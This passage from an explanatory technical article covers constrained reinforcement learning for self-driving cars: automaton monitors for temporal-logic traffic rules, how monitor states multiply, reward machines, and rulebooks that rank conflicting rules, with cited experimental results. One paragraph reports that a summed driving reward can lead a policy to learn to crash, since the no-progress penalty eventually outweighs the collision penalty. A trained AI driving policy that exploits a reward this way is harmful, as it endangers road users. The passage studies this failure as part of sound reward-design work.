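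Standard reinforcement learning relies on the *Markov assumption* that rewards and costs depend only on the current state and action. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) point out in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* that a reward defined directly from an LTL formula breaks this assumption, because the formula applies to a whole trajectory.

A monitor, the automaton that checks a rule during the drive, supplies the missing information. For "stop before entering the junction", three states are enough:

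| Monitor state | Event | Next state | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must stop | Car stands still near the line | May enter | 0 |
| Must stop | Car enters the junction | Violated | 1 |
| May enter | Car leaves the junction | Must stop | 0 |
| Violated | Car leaves the junction | Must stop | 0 |

The monitor keeps its current state at any other event. The policy can receive this state as three numbers: (1, 0, 0) for "must stop", (0, 1, 0) for "may enter" and (0, 0, 1) for "violated". The two cars at the line now give the policy different inputs, so it can brake in one case and accelerate in the other. Zhang and colleagues pass the monitor state to their driving policy in this form.

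If the simulator has state set $S$ and the monitor has state set $Q$, the policy now chooses each action based on a pair from $S \times Q$. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) notes that, for its task of satisfying an LTL formula, such a policy needs no memory beyond the current pair.

### How monitor states multiply

*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) tracks two specifications at once, so each state in its model combines an environment state with a state from each specification's automaton. With $K$ automata of $q$ states each, there are up to $q^K$ joint automaton states. If each automaton has three states, there are up to 27 joint states for three automata and up to 59,049 for ten.

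Some driving rules need a monitor with more than three states. If a simulator advances in tenths of a second, the three-second countdown in the safe-gap rule takes about 30 states, and the ordinary and violation states bring the total to 32. With one copy of this monitor for each of eight nearby cars, the monitors have $32^8$ joint states, or about 1.1 trillion.

Many combinations of monitor states can't occur. For example, a car can't be waiting at a stop sign while merging onto a motorway. If at most two of ten three-state monitors can be away from their starting states at once, the number of joint states falls from 59,049 to at most 1 + 10 × 2 + 45 × 4 = 201.

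Many traffic rules need no memory. Lercher and colleagues single out two German interstate rules for their complex temporal structure, the safe-gap rule and a rule about vehicles entering from an access ramp. The other rules only require a condition to hold at every step. If the monitor penalizes each violating step separately, such a rule adds no memory state. If two of ten rules need three-state monitors and the other eight need no memory, there are nine joint monitor states (3 × 3).

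The policy's input grows more slowly than the number of combinations of monitor states. Ten three-state monitors add only 30 numbers to the input if each state of each monitor has its own number. A neural network can learn to brake when a monitor is in the "must stop" state, whatever states the others are in, and apply this to combinations that did not occur in training. This can fail where rules interact, for example if a car behind is too close for the policy to brake hard.

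### How large one automaton can get

The stop monitor is small because it is easy to build by hand. Software that translates an LTL formula automatically can produce a much larger one. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (2012) describes the traditional route, which has two steps. A formula of length $n$ first becomes a *nondeterministic* automaton with up to about $2^n$ states. Such an automaton may have several possible next states, as if it could guess what will happen later. A monitor that runs alongside the car can't guess, so the software then builds a deterministic automaton that keeps track of all the guesses at once. The result has at most

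$$2^{O(2^{\,n+\log n})}$$

states, and some formulas need at least $2^{2^{\Omega(n)}}$. The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ hide constants. Without them, $2^{2^n}$ is 256 for $n=3$, 65,536 for $n=4$ and about 4.3 billion for $n=5$.

Restricting the rules to prohibitions doesn't avoid the worst case. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that a proof of doubly exponential growth uses a requirement that a monitor can always judge satisfied or violated after finitely many steps.

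Writing rules about the past helps more. De Giacomo, Li and colleagues (2025) compare two logics for finite sequences that can express the same requirements in *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives*. Formulas about the future can need doubly exponential automata, while formulas purely about the past need at most singly exponential ones. A monitor for a past formula only has to store whether each part of the formula is currently true, which gives at most $2^n$ combinations for $n$ parts. The stop rule is about the past because it requires a car entering a junction to have stood still near the line at some point since it last left one. The German safe-gap rule also depends on the past, because it takes into account whether a cut-in began in the last three seconds.

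### One monitor per rule or one for all

A team can give each rule its own monitor, or join all the formulas with "and" and translate the result into a single automaton. Suppose there are ten rules, each either intact or broken, and a broken rule stays broken. Separate monitors have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 joint states. The single automaton needs only two states, "all intact" and "at least one broken", and adding a redundant rule doesn't change it.

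But this automaton doesn't identify which rule the car broke, and after one violation it can't register another. It therefore supports only one cost function and one limit, so training can't raise the multiplier on tailgating alone. Recording each rule's violations would restore the states that the merger removed. The team would also have to retranslate the whole formula whenever it changed a rule.

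Separate monitors keep the costs apart but can miss a conflict between rules. Suppose one rule requires the car to turn left eventually and another forbids left turns. Neither monitor detects a problem at the start of the trip, but a single automaton that combines both rules starts in a state from which no drive can succeed.

How far software can shrink the single automaton depends on the logic. According to *LTLf Synthesis on Probabilistic Systems* (2020), specialised tools for finite sequences produce the smallest possible automaton, while existing tools can't effectively minimise automata for infinite sequences. Finite sequences often suit driving because simulated trips end. De Giacomo and colleagues avoid translating one long formula in a single step by building small automata for its parts and then combining them.

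Zhang and colleagues argue that separate monitors scale easily to large rule sets. Building the monitors and calculating the costs do scale easily, but the policy still has to learn what to do in the combinations of monitor states that occur.

### Rare combinations and rare rules

If three monitors are each away from their starting states on 5% of steps, independently of one another, all three are away together on about one step in 8,000. Zhang and colleagues trained their driving policies for 100,000 steps, which would include only about a dozen of these.

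A rule may also apply only rarely. Suppose a car can break the stop rule on only 0.5% of steps, and the limit allows violations on 1% of all steps. The car can then break the rule at every opportunity and stay within the limit. The multiplier falls to zero, and training stops discouraging the violations. Developers could instead divide the violations by the number of steps on which the rule applies, but a batch of 2,000 steps contains only about ten of those, so the estimate would be very noisy.

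The team can also start more training drives at junctions with stop signs. This gives the policy more practice, but the average cost in training no longer matches the average on ordinary trips, so the team needs to adjust the limit.

### When success is the only signal

Rules that contain "eventually" add another difficulty, because early attempts may never earn a reward if the policy receives one only when the monitor reaches its final state. Manganaris and colleagues tested two remedies on a simulated point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. Their method, ACQL, gives the policy its current subgoal. After a failed attempt, it relabels the data as if the place the robot reached had been the goal, so that failures also provide a signal. For safety, it learns to predict whether the worst future moment will be unsafe, rather than the sum of all future costs.

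They compared ACQL with the Logical Options Framework (LOF), an earlier method that trains a separate policy for each subgoal and subtracts a large penalty for every unsafe step. The table shows success rates averaged over the three robots.

| Task | ACQL (%) | LOF (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach goal 1, then goal 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Reach both goals in any order | 97 | 90 |
| Reach one goal and never enter a region | 93 | 8 |
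| Avoid a region until goal 1, then reach goal 2 | 82 | 0 |
| Keep alternating between goals and never enter a region | 74 | 0 |

LOF did well on tasks with two goals but almost always failed when a task included a forbidden region, even with only one goal. ACQL was nearly as successful on that one-goal task as on tasks without a forbidden region. The effect of adding a safety rule therefore depended heavily on how the method enforced it.

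Removing either remedy sharply lowered success. Without relabelling, ACQL's average success rate fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. In a separate comparison on tasks with safety rules, replacing the worst-moment prediction with the usual sum of costs reduced success from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of four cost limits.

### Longer specifications

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods that train one policy to follow many LTL formulas. In one environment, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a given order while avoiding others. The tests used formulas like those in training, then unfamiliar ones, which were generally longer.

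| Method | Information about the formula | Success, familiar → unfamiliar (%) | Violations, familiar → unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Whole remaining formula | 58 → 4 | 21 → 40 |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals chosen by a search | 85 → 63 | 9 → 11 |
| RAD-embeddings | Summary of the automata | 92 → 69 | 6 → 15 |
| DeepLTL | Summary of the subgoal sequence | 84 → 71 | 9 → 13 |
| GenZ-LTL | Current subgoal only | 98 → 96 | 1 → 1 |

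GenZ-LTL lost the least. Its policy receives only the current subgoal, including what to avoid on the way, so a longer formula doesn't give it a new kind of input. The methods differ in other ways too. For example, only GenZ-LTL treats safety as an explicit constraint. A driving policy might also benefit from receiving only the rules that currently apply.

In a grid world of letters, Guo and colleagues also varied the length of the required sequence from two to ten. The success rates of LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL fell steadily as the sequence got longer. Some decline is unavoidable, because a policy with a 98% chance of completing each stage, independent of the others, completes two stages 96% of the time but ten stages only 82% of the time.

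A further experiment increased the number of letters to avoid at each stage, which is closer to adding traffic rules. Violations rose substantially for the methods without explicit safety constraints. GenZ-LTL kept the lowest violation rate but completed fewer tasks. More forbidden letters also leave fewer routes, so the tasks might have been harder even for a perfect policy.

The same problem affects a test in *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026). Three simulated robots pushed a package to a goal, and the only STL rule was that the package must never touch an obstacle. With SafeDiSTL, the robots got the package to the goal without breaking the rule in 35.6% of episodes with one obstacle, 16.2% with two and 3.5% with three.

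Robots trained only to reach the goal, with no penalty for contact, also did worse as obstacles were added. Their rate of reaching the goal, with or without contact, fell from 75.7% to 38.6% and then 17.9%, so the extra obstacles made the task itself harder. Safe success fell by a factor of about ten and the reward-only robots' success by a factor of about four, so the harder task probably explains much of the decline but perhaps not all of it. Each obstacle added a condition to the formula, but training always used one cost, one limit and one multiplier, so the experiment can't show what effect separate constraints would have had.

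SafeDiSTL also has to keep track of the worst violation so far in an episode, because it assigns a cost only when a new violation exceeds that one. A second, milder collision adds no cost. During training, the networks that predict future costs therefore receive the worst violation so far as an extra input.

### Reward machines on the motorway

A *reward machine* is an automaton that outputs rewards as it moves between states. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, say that translating temporal logic into reward machines typically produces large automata that obscure the original task. They keep the machines small by using STL formulas to handle the timing. A formula can turn "too close to the car ahead for ten steps" into a single event that moves the machine to another state, so the machine doesn't need to count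 the steps. The system still has to remember those ten steps, and the policy can receive the formula's robustness as well as the states of the machines.

In Gómez Ruiz and colleagues' simulated motorway, a policy chose when to change lane, speed up or slow down, with three aims: avoid collisions, drive fast and prefer the right-hand lane. These aims often compete, because overtaking a slow car means leaving the right lane. The formulas detected a car that stayed too close, too slow or out of the right lane for ten steps. The researchers tried different rewards and penalties, and changing the penalty for staying out of the right lane affected how often the car kept to it. They didn't train versions with fewer rules, so the experiment doesn't measure what each rule contributed.

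Another of their experiments does show the effect of adding a temporal rule. A cart balancing a pole had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. It earned 2 points per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B, and some policies stayed near A instead of moving on to B. A second machine was then added to end the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row. Without it, some of the ten training runs stalled at a total reward of around 800. With it, all ten reached about 3,000. The extra rule made learning easier by cutting short the episodes in which the cart stayed on the left.

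### Simplifying the rules for the scene

General traffic rules have to cover every situation, but a car faces only one at a time, so Lercher and colleagues simplify the formulas for the current scene before planning. Their algorithm calculates a region that contains every position and speed the car could reach within the planning horizon. If a condition has the same truth value throughout that region, the algorithm replaces the condition with that value. At a junction without priority signs, for example, the algorithm removed the stop-sign and priority rules completely.

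It also uses relationships between other vehicles. Suppose two cars are ahead in the same lane, and the nearer one would stop before the farther one if both braked fully. A safe gap to the nearer car then guarantees a safe gap to the farther one. In an example with two cars, these relationships reduced the number of cases the planner had to distinguish from nine to four. Lercher and colleagues prove that the original and simplified rules allow exactly the same feasible trajectories in that scene.

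They measured the speed-up on recorded traffic:

- Checking 100 planned trajectories in each of 200 interstate scenes became 5.8 times as fast on average, including the time spent on simplification.
- In ten scenes at an intersection without priority signs, checking 20 trajectories per scene against four rules became 8.3 times as fast.
- Calculating which positions and speeds a car could reach without breaking the rules became 12 times as fast in the interstate scenes where the original rules finished within 20 seconds. The original rules timed out in 124 of the 200 scenes, and the simplified rules in only three of those. Counting the original rules' time as 20 seconds in the other 121 raises the average speed-up to 68.

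These are savings in planning time, not in training time or violations. Simplification could reduce the computation needed to run many monitors in a training simulator and remove irrelevant rules from the policy's input. But the software would have to keep the monitors' memory between scenes. For instance, if a car has just cut in, the three-second exception must carry over when the rules are simplified again a second later. Simplification also doesn't give the policy more practice with rules that rarely apply.

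## Ranking traffic rules that conflict

Sometimes a car has to break one traffic rule to obey another, and somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. If a delivery van blocks the car's lane and the line beside the lane is solid, the car can either cross the line or wait behind the van and make no progress. Braking hard for a pedestrian exceeds the deceleration limit that keeps passengers comfortable. In dense traffic, dropping back to restore a safe gap may hold up the drivers behind.

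Such conflicts also occur on real roads. *ScenicRules* describes a case in which a scooter rider fell from a bike lane into the path of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the lane on its left and almost crossed into oncoming traffic. In another case, a Tesla drove into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, so passenger comfort took priority over staying on the correct side of the road.

### How conflicts arise

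Some rules contradict each other wherever both apply. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) describes planning software with one rule that requires a stop of at least one second at stop signs and another that requires a speed of at least 2 m/s. A car can't satisfy both when it passes a stop sign. Engineers can find a contradiction like this by reading the rules and remove it by adding an exception to the minimum-speed rule.

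Other rules conflict only in some scenes. For example, lane keeping conflicts with progress when a broken-down car blocks the lane. Engineers could write an exception for each such scene, such as allowing a car to use a bike lane to avoid a crash, but Halder and colleagues point out that listing every combination of rules that might conflict is cumbersome and often intractable.

An earlier decision can also create a conflict. Huang and colleagues describe a car that is overtaking a long truck when a no-overtaking sign comes up. Their version of the rule requires the car to be in the rightmost lane when it passes the sign. Once the car is alongside the truck with the sign two seconds away, it has to pass the sign in the left lane or hit the truck. Ranking the collision rule first prevents the crash but not the violation. The car could have obeyed every rule only if its driver had looked further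 ahead and stayed behind the truck.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed a general format for ranking rules, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. The format, called a *rulebook*, is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns a number to every possible outcome of a drive, with 0 for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations.

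With a rulebook, no problem is infeasible, because if every available outcome breaks some rule, the car takes the least bad one. How each rule measures a violation therefore matters. If a speed rule only records whether the car ever exceeded 45 km/h, a car that has already done so gains nothing by slowing down. If the rule instead measures the time spent above 45 km/h, slowing down keeps the violation from growing. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes.

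To compare two outcomes $x$ and $y$, let $r(x)$ be the violation of rule $r$ in outcome $x$. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ has a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less:

$$r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a rule } r' \text{ ranked above } r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

A *total order* ranks every pair of rules, while a *partial order* leaves some pairs unranked. Rulebooks allow both, and they also allow several rules to share a rank. Censi and colleagues illustrate the difference with four paths for a car that meets an obstacle:

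| Path | Blocked by obstacle | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: continue straight | Yes | No | Yes |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | No | No | Yes |
| c: swing out around it | No | Yes | No |
| d: swing out on a longer path | No | Yes | No |

The rule against being blocked ranks first, and a preference for short paths ranks last. If lane keeping and clearance are unranked between them, paths b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter, but neither b nor c is better than the other. Ranking lane keeping above clearance makes b the best path, and the opposite ranking makes c the best. When Censi and colleagues tried both rankings in the planner of a research car, the car stayed within the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary when clearance did.

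Leaving some pairs of rules unranked lets a regulator fix the priorities it cares about and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to choose a path, so nuTonomy's developers completed the ranking before the planner used it.

### Where a new rule enters the order

With a total order, the comparison is *lexicographic*, like the order of words in a dictionary. The software keeps only the options that violate the highest-ranked rule least. From those, it keeps the ones that violate the second rule least, and so on down the list.

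The four driving styles from the earlier example show that the effect of adding a rule depends on where it is ranked. Suppose the car uses one style for every trip and its priorities, from highest to lowest, are the gap rule, the speeding rule and progress. Styles C and D never follow too closely and never speed, and C makes more progress, so C is the best choice. If a team inserts the impeding rule just above progress, C remains the best choice because it holds up traffic less than D does, and the rate of close following stays at 0. If the team puts the impeding rule at the top instead, only A and B remain after the first comparison. Both follow too closely all the time, so the rate rises to 1, and B is the better choice because it doesn't speed.

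In general, adding a rule can't increase violations of any rule ranked above it, provided the software finds the exact optimum. The software uses the new rule only to choose among options that already have the lowest possible violations of the higher-ranked rules. Violations of lower-ranked rules may increase. Fixed penalties don't protect higher-ranked rules in this way. For example, adding the impeding rule with the same weight as the others changed the best policy from C to B.

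Censi and colleagues prove a related result for partial orders. Adding a rule below all the others never reverses an existing strict preference between two outcomes. They call adding a rule anywhere else potentially destructive. New safety rules usually belong near the top, so these important additions can also disturb the many rules below them.

Merging rules of equal rank into one score doesn't reverse any strict preference, as long as the score rises whenever the violation of any one rule rises. A weighted sum with positive weights meets this condition, but a score that keeps only the worst violation doesn't.

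### How fast the weights grow

A developer might try to express a strict order through penalty weights. Suppose each of $N$ rules is either satisfied or broken on a drive, rule 1 is the most important, and breaking rule $i$ costs $w_i$. Compare a drive that breaks only rule $i$ with a drive that breaks every rule below it. Under a strict order the second drive is better, so it must have the lower penalty:

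$$w_i > \sum_{j=i+1}^{N} w_j.$$

Every weight therefore has to exceed the sum of all lower weights, unless some combinations of violations can never occur. This condition is also sufficient. When two drives break different rules, the highest-ranked rule that only one of them breaks adds more to that drive's penalty than all lower-ranked rules together can add to the other's.

The smallest whole-number weights that satisfy the condition are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With twelve rules, the top weight is $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ and the weights add up to 4,095. *ScenicRules* follows this pattern by giving a rule the weight $2^m$ if it outranks $m$ others. It has 19 rules, so ranking them all in a strict order would give the top rule a weight of $2^{18} = 262{,}144$.

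Longer lists of rules need much larger weights. nuTonomy's production software used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. A strict order of 200 rules needs a top weight of about $8 \times 10^{59}$. The researchers expected to sort the rules into about a dozen ranked groups, which makes the weights smaller. With 17 equally weighted rules in each of twelve groups, a rule must weigh 18 times as much as a rule in the group below, because it has to outweigh all 17 of those rules and every rule below them. The top weight is then $18^{11}$, or about 64 trillion.

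Such weights make it hard for a policy to learn the low-ranked rules. Suppose a policy breaks the top rule of twelve on 1% of drives, and violations of the other rules don't vary. The total penalty per drive then has a standard deviation of about 204. If the policy completely stops breaking the bottom rule, its average penalty falls by 1. The algorithm needs about 41,500 drives to reduce the standard error of the average to 1. Dividing all the penalties by 2,048 doesn't help, because it shrinks the improvement and the standard error equally.

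The signal becomes clearer as the policy improves. If the policy breaks the top rule on only one drive in 100,000, about 42 drives are enough by the same calculation. A policy trained on such weights would therefore tend to learn low-ranked rules late, after it has almost stopped breaking the important ones.

When violations are measured on a continuous scale, no set of weights can reproduce a strict order. With a weight of 2,048 on the top rule and 1 on a lower rule, a difference of 0.0001 in the top violation counts for about 0.2, so a difference of 1 in the lower violation outweighs it. With a larger weight, the same thing happens at smaller differences. Halder and colleagues note that a single score of any kind, not just a weighted sum, generally can't express a strict order over continuous violations.

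### Two planners that follow a strict order

Engineers have built planners that avoid these difficulties. A planner searches for a new trajectory at each moment, while a trained policy has learned from experience how to act. The planner can compare candidate trajectories directly, so it doesn't have to learn a weak signal from noisy averages.

Veer and colleagues treat each rule as satisfied or broken but use the margins to break ties. For $N$ rules with robustness values $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_N$, the reward for a trajectory is

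$$R(\rho) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(a^{N-i+1}\,\text{step}(\rho_i) + \frac{1}{N}\rho_i\Big),$$

where $\text{step}(\rho_i)$ is 1 if the trajectory satisfies rule $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The number $a$ must be greater than 2, and each $\rho_i$ must lie between $-a/2$ and $a/2$. The powers of $a$ enforce the order. The other terms add up to the average margin, which decides between trajectories that satisfy the same rules.

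With three rules and $a = 2.01$, the value used in the experiments, satisfying the top, second and third rules earns 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01 respectively. A trajectory that satisfies only the top rule therefore earns 2.07 more from the powers of $a$ than one that satisfies only the other two, which earns 6.05. The average margins of two trajectories can differ by at most 2.01, so they can't reverse this order. With $a = 2$, the difference from the powers and the largest possible difference in average margins would both be exactly 2, so the trajectories could tie.

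The guarantee applies to the reward with a sharp step, but gradient-based optimisation needs a smooth function, so Veer and colleagues replace the step with a steep S-shaped curve. Far from a rule's threshold, the curve is almost flat, and the gradient comes mainly from the average margin, in which every rule counts equally. The reward also has many local maxima, so the planner first compares 7,776 rough trajectories and then refines the best one to avoid getting stuck in a poor maximum.

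The test used six rules, ranked in this order: avoid collisions, don't cross solid lines, don't cross dashed lines, line up with the lane, drive at 2 m/s or more, and stay at or below 15 m/s. In each road scene, a stationary car was ahead. The planner crossed the dashed line when the next lane had room. When another car occupied that lane, the planner crossed the solid line onto the shoulder. When the planner's own car was moving slowly enough, it stopped and broke only the minimum-speed rule. When the stationary car left enough space, the planner drove past it within the lane without breaking any rule.

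For two intersection scenes, Veer and colleagues added the stop-sign rule in fourth place, above the minimum-speed rule, so the planner stopped at the sign. The average planning time rose from about 0.09 to 0.10 seconds, though the change of scene may explain some of the increase. Checking every combination of satisfied and broken rules would require solving up to 64 optimisation problems with six rules and 128 with seven, whereas this planner always solves two. The six scenes illustrate how the order works, but they are too few to estimate a violation rate.

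Halder and colleagues' planner ranks twelve STL rules and accounts for how badly each is violated. Keeping a safe gap ranks fifth, keeping traffic flowing tenth, accelerating comfortably eleventh and arriving on schedule last. The car therefore drops back to keep a safe gap even if this holds up other drivers, and it brakes hard when a collision threatens even if this is uncomfortable.

The planner assigns each rule's violation a level and writes the levels side by side as one binary number, with the most important rule on the left. In a small example, a broken-down car blocks the lane. The rules, from most to least important, are to avoid collisions (one binary digit), make progress (three digits) and stay in the lane (two digits).

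| Manoeuvre | Collision level | Progress level | Lane level | Binary score | Ordinary number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the car and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 001 01 | 5 |
| Stay in the lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Hit the car | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 100 00 | 48 |

A lower score is better. A difference in one level outweighs any combination of levels to its right, so the option with the lowest score is also the best choice in the strict order.

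In the full planner, the top two rules are pass-or-fail and the other ten have 32 levels each. The score takes 52 binary digits, and breaking the top rule adds $2^{51}$, or about 2.3 quadrillion. A planner can calculate this score exactly using whole numbers, but neural networks usually calculate with 32-bit numbers, which keep about 24 binary digits. If a team used this score as a training reward, rounding would remove nearly all information about the lowest five rules whenever the car broke the top rule.

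Halder and colleagues compared their single-score method with the standard way of solving lexicographic problems, which optimises one rule at a time and holds the higher rules at the best values found so far. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenes, their method averaged 0.38 seconds per problem and the standard method 4.9 seconds. The standard method also failed to find a solution in 51.3% of scenes, because it had to discard every sampled trajectory that missed a value already fixed for a higher rule. Where it succeeded, the two methods found almost equally good trajectories.

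In one intersection scene, the planner moved the car to the right for an ambulance and later braked hard when another driver cut in. All these tests used the same twelve rules, so we can't tell from them how violations would change with a longer list.

### Policies trained with ranked rules

Trained driving policies have rarely used a strict order of rules. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the driving rewards they reviewed add up their terms. They describe how this can fail when an obstacle blocks the road. The penalty for making no progress grows with every second of waiting until it exceeds the penalty for a collision, so the policy may learn to crash.

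One method in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues used a lexicographic order, with correct lane changes first, then safety, traffic rules and comfort. Each goal had a threshold, and all actions that met it counted as tied on that goal. Without thresholds, the policy would almost never consider the second goal, because that goal only matters among actions that tie on the first, and a neural network's estimates hardly ever tie exactly. But developers have to tune the thresholds by hand, and Abouelazm and colleagues object that a strict order can't give two goals the same importance.

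Huang and colleagues ranked the safe-gap rule (R_G1) first, the rule on no-overtaking signs (R_I6) second, and the rule against driving faster than traffic to the left (R_I2) third. They replaced the usual policy network with a planner that looks two seconds ahead. A learned critic estimates how well the drive will go after those two seconds, and the planner uses this estimate to choose among trajectories. They took the training scenes from 100 recordings of German motorway traffic and added a no-overtaking sign to each recording.

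The critic trained on one rule at a time, for 20,000 steps each. In every phase, the reward combined that rule's robustness (weight 10) with progress (weight 8). The baseline was a planner without learning that checked the rules only within its two-second window.

For a sign 300 metres along the road, the baseline's score began to fall 50 metres before the sign, and the critic's estimate began to fall about 70 metres before it. At the starting speed of 15 m/s, the extra 20 metres give the car about 1.3 more seconds to change lanes. The estimate also fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which is consistent with a car in the left lane having farther to move. However, the critic received the distance to signs up to 100 metres away, while the baseline detected them at 50 metres, so the longer range may explain some of the earlier warning.

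The critic learned some rules better than others. For the safe-gap rule, its predictions eventually accounted for about 90% of the variation in actual returns. Its predictions for the third rule stayed volatile, probably because that rule depends on the movements of several vehicles.

The ranking had no effect on this training, because the three rules never competed in the same reward. Huang and colleagues evaluated the critic by its accuracy, the total reward and maps of its estimates, but did not report violation rates. The maps suggest that learning can help with conflicts that an earlier decision creates, since the critic marks the left lane as risky before the car is trapped there.

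Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, trained a policy for the solid-line conflict. They built 1,000 scenes in the driving simulator CARLA and used 800 for training. In each scene, an object blocked the car's lane somewhere along an 80-metre route. Three LTL rules required the car never to collide, always to stay in its lane and always to stay on the road. Their part of the reward was

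$$h_1 c_{\text{col}}\, r_{\text{col}} + h_1 h_2\,\ell\,\big(c_{\text{lane}}\, r_{\text{lane}} + r_{\text{road}}\big).$$

Each $r$ is −1 if the planned trajectory breaks the corresponding rule and 0 otherwise, $\ell$ is the distance travelled in the step, and the $c$ values are scaling factors. The coefficients $h_1$ and $h_2$ express the ranking. In ordinary driving both are 1. When the car approaches an obstacle, $h_2$ drops to 0.1, which cuts the penalty for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth and leaves the collision penalty unchanged.

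This discount is temporary and does not put the rules in a strict order. The lane penalty grows with distance, so if both scaling factors were 1, driving more than 10 metres outside the lane would still be penalised more than a collision. A separate reward encouraged the car to return to its lane by giving 60 points for finishing there and only 10 for finishing elsewhere.

Bogdoll and colleagues tested the discount with two kinds of policy. One controlled acceleration and turning directly, and the other produced a short trajectory that a controller then followed. Training lasted 40,000 steps, the first 3,000 in simpler traffic.

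| Policy chooses | Without the discount | With the discount |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and turning | Couldn't handle the scenes | No clear change |
| A trajectory | Travelled further and finished more often | Improved further |

The best version still failed in some scenes, usually because it returned to its lane too early. All versions had the same three rules, so the bottom row isolates the effect of relaxing two of them when the lane is blocked. This is closer to a test of ranking than Huang and colleagues' experiment. But the two measures, distance travelled and a finishing score, don't count violations, so they can't show whether the policy also crossed solid lines more often when it didn't need to.

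### Objections to a fixed order

A ranking can contain moral choices that engineers have no authority to make. Censi and colleagues tested a planner on an unavoidable collision. Their car was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead and moved slowly towards it, one in the car's lane and one in the opposite lane. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault took priority, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road. The second ranking reduced the car's liability but led to a faster impact.

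Censi and colleagues agree that engineers shouldn't settle such questions. They propose that regulators set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate, and that manufacturers set the rest. Co-author Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, quoted by Space Media Network, argues that explicit priorities let people understand a machine's hard choices and hold it accountable. Penalty weights contain similar choices, but these are harder to see in a list of numbers.

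Developers can also compare a ranking with people's judgments. *ScenicRules* compares one with a public dataset of human preferences between trajectories and reports good agreement. But such agreement doesn't show what the law should require, since many drivers break the safe-gap rule.

Another objection is that a strict order allows any amount of harm under a lower-ranked rule in exchange for a tiny gain under a higher-ranked one. In an example from Halder and colleagues, one trajectory violates an important rule by 3.005 and a less important one by 100, while another violates them by 3.006 and 2. A strict order selects the first trajectory, although its advantage on the important rule is only 0.001. Taken literally, such an order could stop a car from driving at all if the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision and every movement carries some risk.

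Halder and colleagues address this problem with their levels, which treat small differences as equal. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h can fall in the same level, while 10 km/h falls in a worse one. This makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it, because 3.005 and 3.006 could still lie on opposite sides of a boundary. Developers can also give two rules the same rank and add their violations, as rulebooks allow, but then they must choose weights for those two rules.

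The right order may also depend on the scene, though a single order can handle some differences between scenes. Staying in the lane matters more when a lorry is coming the other way than on an empty road, but the collision rule already accounts for the lorry. With a single order, Veer and colleagues' planner moved into the next lane, moved onto the shoulder, stopped or stayed in its lane, depending on what was around it.

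When a single ranking of the rules isn't enough, engineers can write a condition into a rule. Halder and colleagues rank their ambulance rule above lane keeping but apply it only when an ambulance is close. Engineers can also change the priorities when the scene changes, as Bogdoll and colleagues did near obstacles. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that rewards that switch between situations need a lot of expert knowledge and become hard to scale as the conditions grow more complex. In the experiment by Bogdoll and colleagues, the simulator also indicated when an obstacle was near. The reward is used only during training, so the trained policy has to detect from its own view of the road when it may cross the line.

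## How to measure the effect of one more rule

A longer list of rules can look harmful or harmless depending on how a team counts violations. Suppose a driving policy meets each rule on 99% of trips, independently of the others. With three rules, 97.0% of trips are free of violations. That share falls to 90.4% with ten rules and 60.5% with fifty, even though the policy still meets each rule on 99% of trips. To keep the share at 97.0% with ten rules, the policy would have to meet each rule on 99.7% of trips.

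The share of trips without violations also depends on how much the violations overlap. If the car breaks each of ten rules on 1% of its trips, the share is 99% when it breaks them all on the same trips and 90% when it never breaks two on the same trip. With fifty rules, the share can be anywhere from 50% to 99%.

Averaging over the rules can hide violations instead. If a policy meets each of three rules on 90% of trips and the team adds seven rules that it never breaks, average compliance rises from 90% to 97% with no change in the driving. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, tested a driving model on three rules from *The Highway Code* before training it on them. The model's overall pass rate was 92.9%, but it broke the rule on giving way to pedestrians and cyclists in every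 frame where that rule applied.

### Steps, active frames and trips

Suppose a car passes one stop sign during a trip of 1,000 steps. The stop rule applies for 10 steps, and the car breaks it on 5 of them.

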